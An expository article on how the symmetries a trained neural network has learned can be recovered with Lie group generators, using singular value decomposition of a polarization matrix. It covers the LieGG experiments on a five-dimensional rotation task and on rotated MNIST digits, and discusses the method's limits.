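# Recovering the symmetries a neural network has learned, and how depth and size affect them

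## Symmetries, Lie groups and generators

A symmetry of a task is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer unchanged. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a shift of ten pixels, and the energy of a molecule does not depend on which way the molecule faces. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. The network can respect a symmetry because its architecture guarantees it, or because training happened to produce weights that respect it. In the second case nobody has written the symmetry down, so the trained network has to be analyzed to find out whether the symmetry is there and how closely the network respects it. The mathematics for this comes from the theory of continuous transformations that Sophus Lie began in the nineteenth century.

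### Groups, orbits and invariance

The rotations of an image, such as a handwritten 3, about its centre form a group. A turn of 20° followed by one of 30° is the same as a single turn of 50°, a turn of 0° does nothing, and a turn of −20° undoes a turn of 20°. Hall, in *An Elementary Introduction to Groups and Representations*, lists four requirements for a group: combining any two elements gives an element of the group (closure), how a chain of combinations is bracketed makes no difference (associativity), one element does nothing (the identity), and every element has one that undoes it (its inverse). Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, use a small group called C4 as their running example. It consists of the rotations of a square by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°.

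The orbit of an input is the set of inputs that the group's transformations can produce from it. Under the quarter turns, the 3 has an orbit of four images. Under all rotations, its orbit is a closed loop of images, one for each angle. A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the group, which means f takes a single value on each orbit. A digit classifier that outputs "3" at every angle is invariant on that orbit.

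The output of some networks should change with the input. For example, if a network marks the pixels of a digit that belong to the pen stroke, rotating the digit should rotate the marking by the same angle. This property is called equivariance and is written f(g·x) = g·f(x), where the g on the right acts on outputs. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* that invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged.

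Digits also show why one might not want a full symmetry. Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* that written characters keep their identity when shifted or resized but not when rotated, since a 6 turns into a 9. A classifier cannot be exactly invariant to rotations of up to 30° and no further, because symmetries are closed under composition. Six turns of 30° make a half turn, so a function that never changes under a 30° turn gives the 6 and the 9 the same label. A good digit classifier can instead give the same answer near the upright position and a different one somewhere further along the orbit.

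### Lie groups and their generators

A Lie group is a group whose elements vary smoothly. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein describe it as both a group and a smooth manifold (a space that looks flat from close up). The rotations of the plane form a Lie group with one parameter, the angle. Because the elements vary smoothly, we can differentiate them with respect to the parameter. For linear transformations, the derivative at zero is a matrix called the generator, which gives the direction in which each point starts to move as the parameter increases from zero.

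The matrix exponential leads back from the generator to the finite transformations. For a square matrix A it is the usual power series,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …,

where I is the identity matrix. Hall proves that the series converges for every A, and that the derivative of exp(tA) with respect to t, taken at t = 0, is A itself.

Let J be the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Multiplying J by itself gives J² = −I, so J³ = −J, J⁴ = I, and the powers repeat from there. Put tJ into the series and collect the terms in I and the terms in J:

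exp(tJ) = (1 − t²/2! + t⁴/4! − …) I + (t − t³/3! + t⁵/5! − …) J = cos t · I + sin t · J.

The matrix exp(tJ) has rows (cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t). This is the rotation through the angle t, so J generates the rotations of the plane. J sends the point (1, 0) to (0, 1), which means that under a small turn the point starts to move at right angles to the line joining it to the origin. With t = 0.1 radians (a little under 6°), the straight step I + tJ takes the point to (1, 0.1), slightly outside the unit circle, while the true rotation takes it to about (0.995, 0.0998). Splitting the turn into many smaller steps shrinks the error, and in the limit their product is exactly exp(tJ).

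Other generators of the plane work in the same way:

| Transformation | Generator, by rows | Direction in which (x, y) starts to move | Finite transformation, by rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | (0, −1), (1, 0) | (−y, x): around the origin | (cos t, −sin t), (sin t, cos t) |
| Scaling | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (x, y): away from the origin | (eᵗ, 0), (0, eᵗ) |
| Shear | (0, 1), (0, 0) | (y, 0): sideways, in proportion to height | (1, t), (0, 1) |

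The square of the shear generator is zero, so its exponential series stops after two terms. A 2×2 matrix always leaves the origin where it is, so shifts require writing the point as (x, y, 1) and using 3×3 matrices. For transformations that no matrix can express, the generator is a vector field, an arrow at every point giving the direction of motion there.

The generators of a Lie group form its Lie algebra. For groups of matrices, Hall defines the Lie algebra as the set of all matrices X such that exp(tX) lies in the group for every real number t. The Lie algebra is a vector space, so sums and multiples of generators are also generators, which is why ordinary linear algebra can find them. In n dimensions, the generators of rotation are the skew-symmetric matrices, which change sign when their rows and columns are swapped. There are n(n − 1)/2 independent ones, which gives one in the plane,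 three in space, and ten in five dimensions.

The Lie algebra is also closed under the commutator XY − YX. If X is J and Y is the shear generator, the commutator has rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1) and generates a squeeze, which narrows the plane in one direction and stretches it in the other. A smooth function that is exactly invariant to rotation and to that shear is therefore also invariant to the squeeze, even if no squeezed examples appeared in training.

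### Derivatives along a generator

The software that trains a network by differentiating the error with respect to the weights can also differentiate the output with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. The result is called the input gradient. For a network F that takes n numbers and returns one, it is the list of n partial derivatives ∂F/∂x₁, …, ∂F/∂xₙ, written ∇F(x). A small step v in the input changes the output by about ∇F(x)·v, the sum of the products of matching entries. A generator A moves x in the direction Ax, so the output starts to change at the rate ∇F(x)·Ax. (With images, the generator acts on the plane in which the picture lies, and the step is the resulting change in pixel values.) This rate is the simplest case of the Lie derivative, which Gruver and colleagues used to measure equivariance.

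If the rate is zero at every point of an orbit, F is constant along that orbit. The path x(t) = exp(tA)x has velocity A x(t), so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate ∇F(x(t))·A x(t). This is zero for every t by assumption, hence F(exp(tA)x) = F(x) for every t. The same reasoning covers groups with several generators. Otto and colleagues recall that every element connected to the identity by a continuous path is a finite product of exponentials, so the argument can be applied to each exponential in turn.

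A function's rate of change under rotation can be zero at one point even though larger rotations of that point change the output. For example, let F(x, y) = x. At (1, 0), its gradient is (1, 0) and J moves the point in the direction (0, 1), so the rate is zero. Rotating the point by 10° lowers the output only from 1 to 0.985, but rotating it by 90° lowers the output to 0, and rotating it by 180° lowers it to −1.

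Local invariance and finite invariance are easily confused. Local invariance means that the derivative of the output along the generator is zero at a given input, while finite invariance means that the output stays the same after a transformation of a definite size. If the magnitude of the derivative never exceeds δ anywhere along the orbit, rotating the input by t radians changes the output by at most tδ, or about 3.14δ for a half turn. Using this bound requires knowing the derivative along the whole path, but experimenters usually have it only at the inputs in a dataset. Those inputs sample the orbits fairly well if the dataset contains each object at many angles, but only at one place on each orbit if every digit is upright. Gruver and colleagues accordingly treat the derivative as a proxy for strict global equivariance. They add that the global property also covers drastic changes, such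 as a shift by 75% of an image, that one may not want a classifier to ignore.

Derivatives cannot detect discrete symmetries. The group of quarter turns has no generators because its smallest turn is 90°. J is not a generator of this group because exp(tJ) must be in the group for every t, and it is only in the group at the quarter turns. For example, the function cos(4θ), where θ is the angle of a point, is invariant to quarter turns, yet its derivative along J is non-zero almost everywhere. Rotations together with reflections have the same Lie algebra as rotations alone, so we cannot tell from generators alone whether a network is also invariant to reflections. Otto and colleagues prove that a complete test requires a zero derivative along a set of generators at every input, plus a direct check of one finite transformation from each separate piece of the group, such as a single reflection.

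### Nullspaces and singular values

The condition ∇F(x)·Ax = 0, used so far to test whether a network respects a known generator A, can also be solved for an unknown A. The condition is linear in the entries of A, so each example x in a dataset gives one linear equation. Stacking these equations gives a matrix with one row per example (the network polarization matrix of the next section). The generators that satisfy all the equations form the nullspace of this matrix, the set of vectors it sends to zero.

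A trained network rarely satisfies the equations exactly, and when it doesn't, the nullspace contains only the zero vector. The singular value decomposition can still find approximate solutions. It describes any matrix as an operation that splits a vector along a set of perpendicular directions, stretches or shrinks each part by its own factor, called a singular value, and places the results along a new set of perpendicular directions. Directions with a singular value of zero are in the nullspace, and the matrix sends directions with a small singular value nearly to zero.

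For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) sends (1, −1) to zero. If the last entry is changed to 1.02, the matrix sends only the zero vector to zero, but its singular values are about 2.01 and 0.01, and the direction for the smaller one is still very nearly (1, −1). With a gap that wide, it is easy to tell which singular value to treat as zero. When the singular values fall off gradually, the number of generators depends on the chosen cutoff.

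The singular values also depend on the scale of the network's output. Dividing the output by ten divides every singular value by ten without changing what the network has learned. In the extreme case, a network that returns the same number for every input has only zero singular values and is invariant to every transformation, but this invariance is useless.

### Built-in and learned symmetry

The standard example of a built-in symmetry is the convolution, the basic layer of many image networks. It slides a small filter over the image and applies the same weights at every position, which is called weight-tying. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, whereas a layer connecting every pixel of a 28×28 image to every pixel of an output of the same size would need 614,656. Weight-tying ensures that shifting the input by a whole number of pixels shifts the output by the same amount, apart from effects at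 the border. This holds for any values of the nine weights, even before training. Researchers have since designed layers that build in symmetry under rotations, reflections and other groups of transformations.

A learned symmetry has no such guarantee. The network can learn it from the original data, if the same kind of object appears at many angles, or from data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples with their labels unchanged (or transformed to match, when the goal is equivariance). Augmentation penalises the network for wrong answers on the copies it sees, but it does not constrain the weights, and nothing forces the behaviour to carry over to inputs unlike those in training.

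Whether to hard-code a symmetry depends on the task. Otto and colleagues note that models that exploit symmetry can need less data and fewer parameters, and can extrapolate beyond the data. They also note that many real problems are only weakly symmetric, because gravity or friction breaks the symmetry. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which hard-coding a symmetry did not always improve generalization. Gruver and colleagues would keep explicit constraints for cases that demand exactness, such as the rotation of molecules.

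A full description of a learned symmetry covers which symmetry the network learned, how exactly it holds, and on which inputs. Moskalev and colleagues measure the first two separately, as symmetry bias and symmetry variance. A network can do well on one of the three and poorly on another. For example, if the recovered generator has rows (0, −1.2) and (1, 0), it moves points around ellipses, and the network could be perfectly invariant to that motion but only roughly invariant to true rotation. Another network might have the right generator and a tiny derivative along it on every photograph in its test set, but lose the invariance on medical scans.

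## Recovering the rotation group from a regression network

LieGG, short for Lie group generators, finds the generators of a learned symmetry without a list of candidates. Moskalev and colleagues train a network, build a matrix from its input gradients, and look for the vectors that this matrix sends almost to zero. The method works with any architecture whose output is differentiable with respect to the input. The first test was a regression problem with an exact rotation symmetry in five dimensions, so the result could be checked against a known answer.

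### One equation per example

The method rests on a theorem from Peter Olver's textbook on Lie groups and differential equations. It concerns the solutions of an equation F(x) = 0. The unit circle, for instance, is the set of solutions of x₁² + x₂² − 1 = 0. Let G be a connected Lie group of linear transformations, and suppose the gradient of F is non-zero at every solution. Then the transformations in G carry solutions to solutions if and only if

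∇F(x)·Ax = 0 at every x with F(x) = 0,

for every generator A of G. (Olver's version covers several equations at once, in which case their gradients must be linearly independent at every solution.)

Moskalev and colleagues apply this to data using a discriminator, a function that is zero on a dataset's points and non-zero everywhere else. They treat a network trained on the data as approximating this function. For data on a sphere in n dimensions, the discriminator is x₁² + … + xₙ² − 1, and they solve for A by hand. Points with a single coordinate equal to 1 force the diagonal entries of A to be zero. Points with two coordinates equal to 1/√2 force Aᵢⱼ = −Aⱼᵢ. The solutions are the skew-symmetric matrices, which generate the rotations.

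A trained network is too complicated to solve by hand in this way. Written out in entries, the condition is

Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) Aᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0.

For a fixed network and example x, ∂F/∂xᵢ and xⱼ are numbers, and their product is the coefficient of the unknown Aᵢⱼ. Each example of n numbers therefore gives one equation in n² unknowns, and its coefficients form a row of length n². Stacking the rows of all N examples gives the network polarization matrix E. If the column vector a lists the entries of A, the whole system is Ea = 0.

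One then computes the singular value decomposition of E and takes the singular vectors whose singular values are near zero. Each has n² entries, and reshaping it into an n×n matrix gives a recovered generator.

E can have a great many rows, but they don't need to be stored. Hu, Li and Lin (2024), in *Symmetry Discovery for Different Data Types*, solve a similar system for equivariance and instead add up each example's contribution to the n²×n² matrix EᵀE. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the right singular vectors of E, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Squaring loses some precision, so in double-precision arithmetic, rounding errors hide singular values smaller than about 10⁻⁸ of the largest.

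### A worked example in the plane

This example uses the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and an unknown generator with rows (a, b) and (c, d). F₁ and F₂ are the function's two partial derivatives. Each point (x₁, x₂) contributes the row (F₁x₁, F₁x₂, F₂x₁, F₂x₂), which multiplies (a, b, c, d). The table gives the rows for a function that is constant on circles and for one that is constant on slightly flattened ellipses.

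| Point | Row for F = x₁² + x₂² | Row for F = x₁² + 1.2x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0, 2.4) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2.4, 2.4) |

For the circles, the first two rows give a = 0 and d = 0, and the third then gives b + c = 0. So every solution is a multiple of the rotation generator J, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The singular values are about 4.27, 2, 1.32 and 0.

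For the ellipses, a and d are again zero, but now 2b + 2.4c = 0. The solution is the matrix with rows (0, −1.2) and (1, 0), which moves points along the ellipses on which F is constant.

Three equations in four unknowns always have a non-zero solution, so a solution from three points is very weak evidence of a symmetry. For example, the function x₁³ + x₂² has no continuous linear symmetry. At the same three points its rows are (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2) and (3, 3, 2, 2), and the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (3, 0) satisfies all three equations. A fourth point, (2, 1), has the row (24, 12, 4, 2) and rules that matrix out, because 12·(−2) + 4·3 = −12, not 0.

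Both solutions in the table remain solutions however many points are added. For the circles, every point gives a row proportional to (x₁², x₁x₂, x₁x₂, x₂²), whose middle entries are equal, so J always satisfies the equation. More generally, Hu and colleagues require enough examples that no additional one would raise the rank of the matrix (the number of independent rows). With fewer, the solution contains redundant, wrong generators.

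### Symmetry variance and symmetry bias

Symmetry variance measures how much the output changes along the direction in which it changes least. To derive it, start from the mean squared change in the output when exp(tA) acts on every example:

R = (1/N) Σₓ (F(exp(tA)x) − F(x))².

For small t, the change in F at x is t ∇F(x)·Ax plus terms of order t². The number ∇F(x)·Ax is the entry of Ea that belongs to x. Squaring and averaging gives

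R = (t²/N) ‖Ea‖² + terms of order t³.

The vector a is a combination of the singular vectors v₁, v₂, … of E, so ‖Ea‖² = Σₗ σₗ²(vₗ·a)², where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values. The length of a has to be fixed, since 2A generates the same transformations as A at twice the speed. If the length is 1, the numbers (vₗ·a)² add up to 1, and ‖Ea‖² is a weighted average of the squared singular values. It is smallest when a is the singular vector with the smallest singular value, σ. Moskalev and colleagues therefore define the symmetry variance as σ²/N.

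Symmetry bias is the distance between a recovered generator and the nearest generator of the true group, so computing it, unlike the variance, requires knowing the true symmetry. The recovered generator is the singular vector reshaped into a matrix V, and the distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. If the true group consists of rotations, the nearest generator is the skew-symmetric matrix (V − Vᵀ)/2, and the bias is the size of the symmetric part, (V + Vᵀ)/2. For V of length 1, the bias runs from 0 for a pure rotation generator to 1 for a pure scaling or squeeze. A random 5×5 matrix of length 1 has a bias of about 0.77, because symmetric matrices make up 15 of the 25 dimensions, so a bias of 0.5 in five dimensions would be poor evidence of rotation.

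In the ellipse example, the smallest singular value is exactly zero, so the symmetry variance is zero. To find the bias, we rescale the solution (0, −1.2, 1, 0) to length 1, which gives about (0, −0.768, 0.640, 0). The nearest skew-symmetric matrix has −0.704 and 0.704 as its middle two entries. Each differs from the corresponding entry in the rescaled solution by 0.064, so the distance is 0.064 × √2, or about 0.09.

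The output does change under true rotation. Its mean squared rate of change along J, also rescaled to length 1, is about 0.027 over the three points.

The symmetry variance can also be positive when the bias is zero. One example has many points spread evenly around the unit circle and F = x₁² + x₂² + 0.1 cos(4θ), where θ is the angle of the point. The cosine term makes F vary along the circle, so the symmetry variance is 0.04. But the term's effects on the last singular vector cancel around the circle, so that vector is still exactly J and the bias is zero.

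### The experiment in five dimensions

Moskalev and colleagues took their regression task from earlier work by Finzi, Welling and Wilson on equivariant perceptrons. The input is a pair of vectors p and q with five entries each, and the target is

f(p, q) = sin‖p‖ − 0.5‖q‖³ + p·q / (‖p‖‖q‖).

The first two terms depend only on the lengths of the vectors, and the third is the cosine of the angle between them. Rotating or reflecting both vectors together changes neither lengths nor angles, so f is invariant to O(5), the group of all rotations and reflections in five dimensions. Without the cosine term, rotating p alone would also leave f unchanged.

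The network was a small multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers with no symmetry built into its architecture. It had ten inputs, four hidden layers of 32 units and one output, with roughly 3,500 weights in total. Its activation function, Swish, is smooth, so the input gradient exists everywhere. Training minimised the squared error on values of f and made no explicit use of rotation. The results cover eight random seeds.

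A general linear transformation of ten numbers has 100 unknown entries. LieGG's code for this task uses one 5×5 matrix A for both vectors, which leaves 25. Each example's row then holds the 25 entries of the matrix ∇ₚF pᵀ + ∇_qF qᵀ. This reduction depends on knowing in advance that the ten inputs are two vectors that transform in the same way. The extraction therefore had to find the rotations among the 5×5 matrices, but not how the inputs group into vectors.

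If F were exactly f, the 5×5 matrix for each example would be symmetric. For instance, the term −0.5‖q‖³ has the gradient −1.5‖q‖q and contributes −1.5‖q‖qqᵀ. Symmetric 5×5 matrices form a 15-dimensional space, and the skew-symmetric matrices, which are perpendicular to them, fill the other 10 dimensions. A perfect network should therefore produce 15 non-zero singular values followed by 10 zeros, and the last 10 singular vectors should span the generators of rotation.

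Moskalev and colleagues found this, to a good approximation. The trained perceptron's singular values fell to about zero, and the singular vectors with these near-zero values had a symmetry bias of about zero. The perceptron had learned the rotations from examples alone, and the extraction identified them without a candidate generator. The result does not cover the reflections in O(5), because they add no generators.

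#### Training-set size

The perceptrons trained on few examples already had accurate generators, so more examples could reduce the bias only a little. The symmetry variance kept falling, however, which means the network came closer to exact invariance along directions that were already right. (Because the task has ten known generators, the variance here is an average over the last ten singular values instead of the smallest alone.) The ripple in the plane shows how the variance can be high even when the bias is low. Fitting errors with no preferred direction raise the small singular values without turning the singular vectors.

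The training schedule helps separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of training length. The network made 900,000/N passes through a training set of size N, up to a limit of 1,000 passes. With any set of 900 examples or more, it therefore processed about 900,000 examples in total, counting repeats. Among those sets, the lower variance came from more varied examples, not longer training. Sets smaller than 900 provided both less variety and less training, so the two effects are harder to separate there.

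#### An untrained equivariant network

As a further check, Moskalev and colleagues ran LieGG on an equivariant perceptron whose architecture guarantees O(5) invariance for any weights. They left the weights at their random starting values and measured zero variance and zero bias. The zero bias is more informative, because an untrained network with tiny outputs would have a small variance anyway.

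This check shows that the extraction finds a symmetry that is certainly present, but it does not measure how often the extraction would produce false positives. The natural test for that would be to train an ordinary perceptron on a target without rotation symmetry. Its 25 singular values should contain no group of ten near zero.

#### Extraction from few samples

LieGG needs much less data than training the network does. Moskalev and colleagues trained the perceptron on the full dataset and then built the polarization matrix from a fraction of it. With 0.25% of the training samples, the extraction was as precise as with all of them. A small sample can be enough because the symmetric matrices have 15 dimensions, so 15 independent rows leave only the ten null directions. In a set of 10,000 samples, 0.25% would give 25 rows. Fewer than 15 rows would produce spurious generators for any network,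 as three points did for x₁³ + x₂².

### Zero sets and regression outputs

Olver's criterion does not match this experiment, because it concerns the set where a discriminator equals zero. The perceptron instead outputs an approximation to f(p, q), which takes many values over the data and is seldom zero. LieGG nevertheless imposes the equation at every training example.

The procedure is sound, but its justification has to come from elsewhere. Hu and colleagues prove a criterion for functions that requires the condition to hold at every input. For an invariant function, the criterion reduces to ∇F(x)·Ax = 0 for all x, which is LieGG's equation.

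Otto and colleagues treat the symmetries of a function as symmetries of its graph, so the same result also follows from Olver's theorem. The graph is the set of pairs (x, y) with y = F(x), which is the zero set of y − F(x). If the group acts on x and leaves y unchanged, Olver's condition on the graph becomes −∇F(x)·Ax = 0 at every x. The theorem also requires a non-zero gradient, which is guaranteed because the derivative of y − F(x) with respect to y is 1.

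The two conditions differ in strength. Consider F = (x₁² + x₂² − 1)·exp(x₁). The exponential is never zero, so F is zero exactly on the unit circle, and rotation carries the circle to itself. On the circle, ∇F is a positive multiple of x, and the equation holds for J. But at radius 2, F varies from about 0.4 on the left to about 22 on the right. Data from the circle alone would give zero variance and a generator with no bias, even though F is far from invariant. In the O(5) task, the outputs differ from example to example, so the experiment tests invariance across many values of the function, which is more than Olver's criterion requires.

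### Null directions that are not symmetries

A singular value can be small for reasons other than a symmetry, such as data that do not fill the input space. If every example lies on the horizontal axis of the plane, x₂ is always zero, and the entries b and d of the generator, which multiply x₂, can take any value. For F = x₁² + x₂², LieGG then finds three null directions instead of one. One of them is a vertical stretch, which changes F everywhere except on the axis. In n dimensions, each missing dimension of the data adds n null directions of this kind. Data that vary only a little in some direction give small singular values instead of zeros, and these are easy to mistake for approximate symmetries. Computing Ax for the examples helps identify these cases, because if A barely moves any of them, the output will barely change whether or not A is a symmetry.

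Hu and colleagues discuss a network that predicts the motion of two bodies from their positions and momenta, eight numbers in all. The bodies have equal mass and the origin is at their centre of mass, so the second body's position and momentum are always the negatives of the first's. If the generator is allowed to mix the two bodies, the solutions include transformations that come from this relation and have no physical meaning. Requiring each position and momentum to transform separately left a single near-zero singular value, which corresponds to the rotation.

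The generator's action on the output can be restricted in the same way. In another task from Hu and colleagues, a network predicts the moment of inertia of a rigid body, a symmetric 3×3 matrix. Treating the matrix as nine separate numbers gave 26 near-zero singular values and generators that made no sense. Three of the nine numbers duplicate others, so a generator that only takes differences between duplicates sends every output to zero. When they made the generator act on the rows and columns of the matrix, five near-zero values remained, corresponding to three rotations, one scaling, and a trivial solution that does nothing to inputs or outputs.

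Small gradients can also produce false symmetries. Every entry of a row contains a derivative of F, so where F is nearly flat, the row is close to zero and barely constrains the matrix. For example, (x₁² + x₂² − 1)² is a valid discriminator for the unit circle because it is zero only there, but its gradient is also zero on the circle, so every matrix satisfies the equations. Olver's theorem excludes this case by its condition on the gradient. Any smooth discriminator that is never negative, such as the squared distance from the data, has the same problem because it reaches its minimum on the data, where its gradient must be zero.

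In the O(5) task, the network cannot be flat everywhere because it has to reproduce values that vary, and the 15 large singular values confirm that it is not flat. The symmetry variance uses only the smallest singular value, without comparing it to the large ones, so it still depends on the scale of the output. Comparing two networks therefore requires either outputs on a common scale or the ratio of the small singular values to the large ones.

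The average also weights examples unevenly. In the O(5) target, the term −0.5‖q‖³ contributes to a row in proportion to the cube of the length of q. An example with q twice as long adds 64 times as much to EᵀE through that term, so a few long vectors can dominate the extraction.

### How many generators there are

In the O(5) task, one knows to expect ten generators, but for an unknown symmetry one has to choose a cutoff for the singular values. *LieDiscover* (2026) points out that a fixed cutoff depends on the scale of the matrix, and that choosing the largest gap between successive singular values can miss approximate symmetries. It instead divides the singular values by the largest one, keeps several gaps as candidates, and screens them by their residuals and stability.

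When the data are noisy, estimating the number of generators can cause more error than estimating their directions. Karjol, Laxmi and AP (2026), in *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery*, tested estimators on synthetic energy functions of five variables with known rotation symmetries. With 1,024 noisy samples, one baseline recovered the space of generators to within about half a degree when given the correct number of generators. When it also had to estimate the number, most of its error came from getting that number wrong.

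They also took a function with full rotation symmetry in five dimensions and added ε times a term that preserves only four of the ten generators. The exact number of preserved generators is four for every non-zero ε and ten at ε = 0. The smallest eigenvalue that reveals the broken symmetries grows only as ε², so at ε = 0.01 it is a hundredth of its size at ε = 0.1. A trained network always has some fitting error, so a count of ten generators depends on the tolerance used, which should be reported with the result.

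A reliable count of generators should not change with the cutoff. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic Lie point symmetries of differential equation systems* (2026) reports eleven generators for one of its systems, and the rank used to count them stayed at eleven for relative cutoffs from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹². Few trained networks will give a stable count over such a wide range, but it is easy to plot the count against the cutoff for them too.

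The symmetry bias is computed separately for each singular vector, so it doesn't show whether the count is right. If nine vectors pass the cutoff in the O(5) task and all nine are perfect rotation generators, every bias is zero although one generator is missing. The individual vectors also mean little, since any linear combination of valid generators is valid too. *LieStoNet* (2026), which learns symmetries of random dynamical systems, therefore compares whole spaces of generators, using the principal angles between the recovered space and the true one.

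### Closure under the commutator

If f is exactly invariant, its generators are closed under the commutator. Karjol and colleagues show that if the derivatives of f along two generators X and Y are zero at every input, then differentiating them again also gives zero. The derivative of f along the commutator is the difference of two of these second derivatives, so it is zero too.

The argument fails for the approximate nullspace that LieGG computes. A quantity can be small while its derivative is large. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. So a network's output may change very little along X and Y at the examples but a lot along their commutator. The singular value decomposition returns the best directions one after another and imposes no relation between them.

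*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) uses two shears of the plane to show that a Lie algebra can be larger than the set of generators one starts with. One generator has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the other has rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Their commutator is the squeeze with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which is not a linear combination of the shears, so the algebra has three dimensions. The transformations it generates can carry any non-zero point of the plane to any other, so a continuous function that was exactly invariant to both shears would have to be constant. If LieGG returned these two generators for a network with varying outputs, at least one of them could only be an approximate symmetry.

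One can test for closure by computing the commutator of each pair of recovered generators and measuring how much of it lies outside the span of all the recovered generators. For the ten rotation generators in five dimensions, no part of any commutator should lie outside the span. The test is uninformative for a single generator, because every matrix commutes with itself.

### Inputs outside the sample

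The criterion for functions requires a zero derivative at every input, but the polarization matrix covers only the examples used to build it. Moskalev and colleagues used training samples, where the network fits best and may well be most nearly invariant. If the training vectors point in all directions, they cover the orbits of O(5) well, because an orbit consists of all pairs of vectors with the same two lengths and the same angle between them. However, they don't test invariance at lengths that never occur in training. The output of a perceptron with no built-in symmetry could depend on a vector's direction when the vector is twice as long as any in the training set.

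Computing the residual on separate validation inputs makes the test stricter with little extra work. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic Lie point symmetries of differential equation systems* accepts a generator only if its residual on an independent validation set is below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and its eleven generators had residuals of about 10⁻¹³ or less. A trained network needs a much looser threshold. Because the residual is still a derivative, the last step is to apply exp(tA) with a large t, such as a rotation by 90°, and compare the network's outputs before and after.

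## Rotated digits: how depth and parameter count change the recovered symmetry

The inputs in the O(5) task were vectors, which can be rotated exactly. Images are harder because rotating one changes hundreds of pixel values and the pixel grid makes the result inexact. Moskalev and colleagues adapted LieGG to images and ran it on perceptrons that classify rotated handwritten digits. They then trained perceptrons of many depths and sizes on the same digits to see which learned the rotation most accurately.

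### From pixels to four unknowns

Rotated MNIST is a set of 28×28 greyscale images of randomly rotated digits. A perceptron receives each image as a list of 784 numbers. A matrix that transforms this list has 614,656 entries, and almost all such matrices would turn the digit into noise. Moskalev and colleagues instead let the generator act on the image plane, so it is a 2×2 matrix A with four unknown entries.

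Let b(x) be the brightness at position x, measured from the centre of the image. The generator moves x in the direction Ax, and the brightness found there changes at the rate ∇b(x)·Ax. The network's output F responds in proportion to its derivative with respect to that pixel, g(x) = ∂F/∂b(x). Adding up the pixels gives the condition for invariance:

Σₓ g(x) ∇b(x)·Ax = 0.

The coefficient of the entry Aₖⱼ is the sum over all pixels of g(x) · ∂b/∂xₖ · xⱼ. Each image therefore contributes a row of four numbers to the polarization matrix.

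A pixel at (0.5, 0.2), where the brightness falls in the upward direction at a rate of 3, has ∇b = (0, −3). If g = 0.1, the pixel adds (0, 0, −0.15, −0.06) to the row. The dot product of this contribution with the rotation generator J, written as the list (0, −1, 1, 0), is −0.15. A direct calculation gives the same value. J moves the position in the direction (−0.2, 0.5), so the brightness changes at the rate −3 × 0.5 = −1.5 and the output changes at the rate 0.1 × (−1.5) = −0.15. Pixels in the blank background contribute nothing because the brightness has no slope there, so the row depends only on the edges of the pen strokes.

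On a raw pixel grid, the brightness jumps at those edges, but the theory assumes a transformation that acts continuously. Moskalev and colleagues therefore apply Gaussian smoothing before training, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. As a result, the recovered generator describes how the network treats slightly blurred digits. Their code then estimates the slope by subtracting neighbouring pixels.

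The code also places the origin at pixel 14, counting from zero, although the centre of a row of 28 pixels is at 13.5. Rotating about a point half a pixel off centre is equivalent to rotating about the centre and then shifting slightly, and a 2×2 matrix cannot represent a shift.

### What a 2×2 generator leaves out

The 2×2 matrices form a four-dimensional space. One dimension is rotation, one is uniform scaling, and the other two are squeezes, along the axes and along the diagonals. A shear is a mixture of rotation and a squeeze. The method cannot detect symmetries outside this space, however well the network has learned them.

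Translation is the most obvious omission, since shifts matter in nearly every vision task. Including it would add only two entries to each row, the sums of g(x) · ∂b/∂x₁ and g(x) · ∂b/∂x₂, for a total of six unknowns.

Changes of colour, brightness or contrast are also missing, because the generator moves pixels without changing their values. Moskalev and colleagues cite work by Chris Olah and others, who found that a network trained on ImageNet had learned symmetries under rotation, scale and hue. A 2×2 generator could express rotation and scale, but not hue or nonlinear distortions of the plane, such as the bending of a pen stroke or a change of perspective. Otto and colleagues have since generalized nullspace methods of this kind to nonlinear group actions.

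These omissions qualify the main claim for LieGG, that it retrieves symmetries without prior knowledge of them. Moskalev and colleagues call the four-dimensional restriction a strong prior, and they justify it by saying that an image has an overwhelming number of possible symmetries. Their method needs less prior knowledge than the Lie derivative of Gruver and colleagues, which requires a specific generator. For images, though, someone still has to choose a family of transformations that contains the right one.

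The choice of family matters because LieGG always returns a matrix, even if the network has learned only to ignore shifts and contrast. One of the four singular values has to be the smallest, and its size is the only sign that the family was a poor choice.

### Differentiating the sum of the outputs

A digit classifier has ten outputs, called logits, and predicts the digit with the largest logit. LieGG's equation is written for a single output. The published code for rotated MNIST starts the backward pass from a vector of ones, so it differentiates the sum of the ten logits. Each image then gives one row instead of ten.

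The sum of the logits can stay the same while individual logits change. Suppose the logits for 6 and 9 are both 5 and the other eight are 0. If a small rotation raises the logit for 6 by 0.1 and lowers the logit for 9 by 0.1, the sum is still 10, but the network now classifies the digit as a 6.

The sum is also an odd quantity to examine in networks trained with cross-entropy, as these were, because that loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit raises the sum by 50 but leaves the loss and the predicted probabilities unchanged. Training therefore does not directly constrain the sum.

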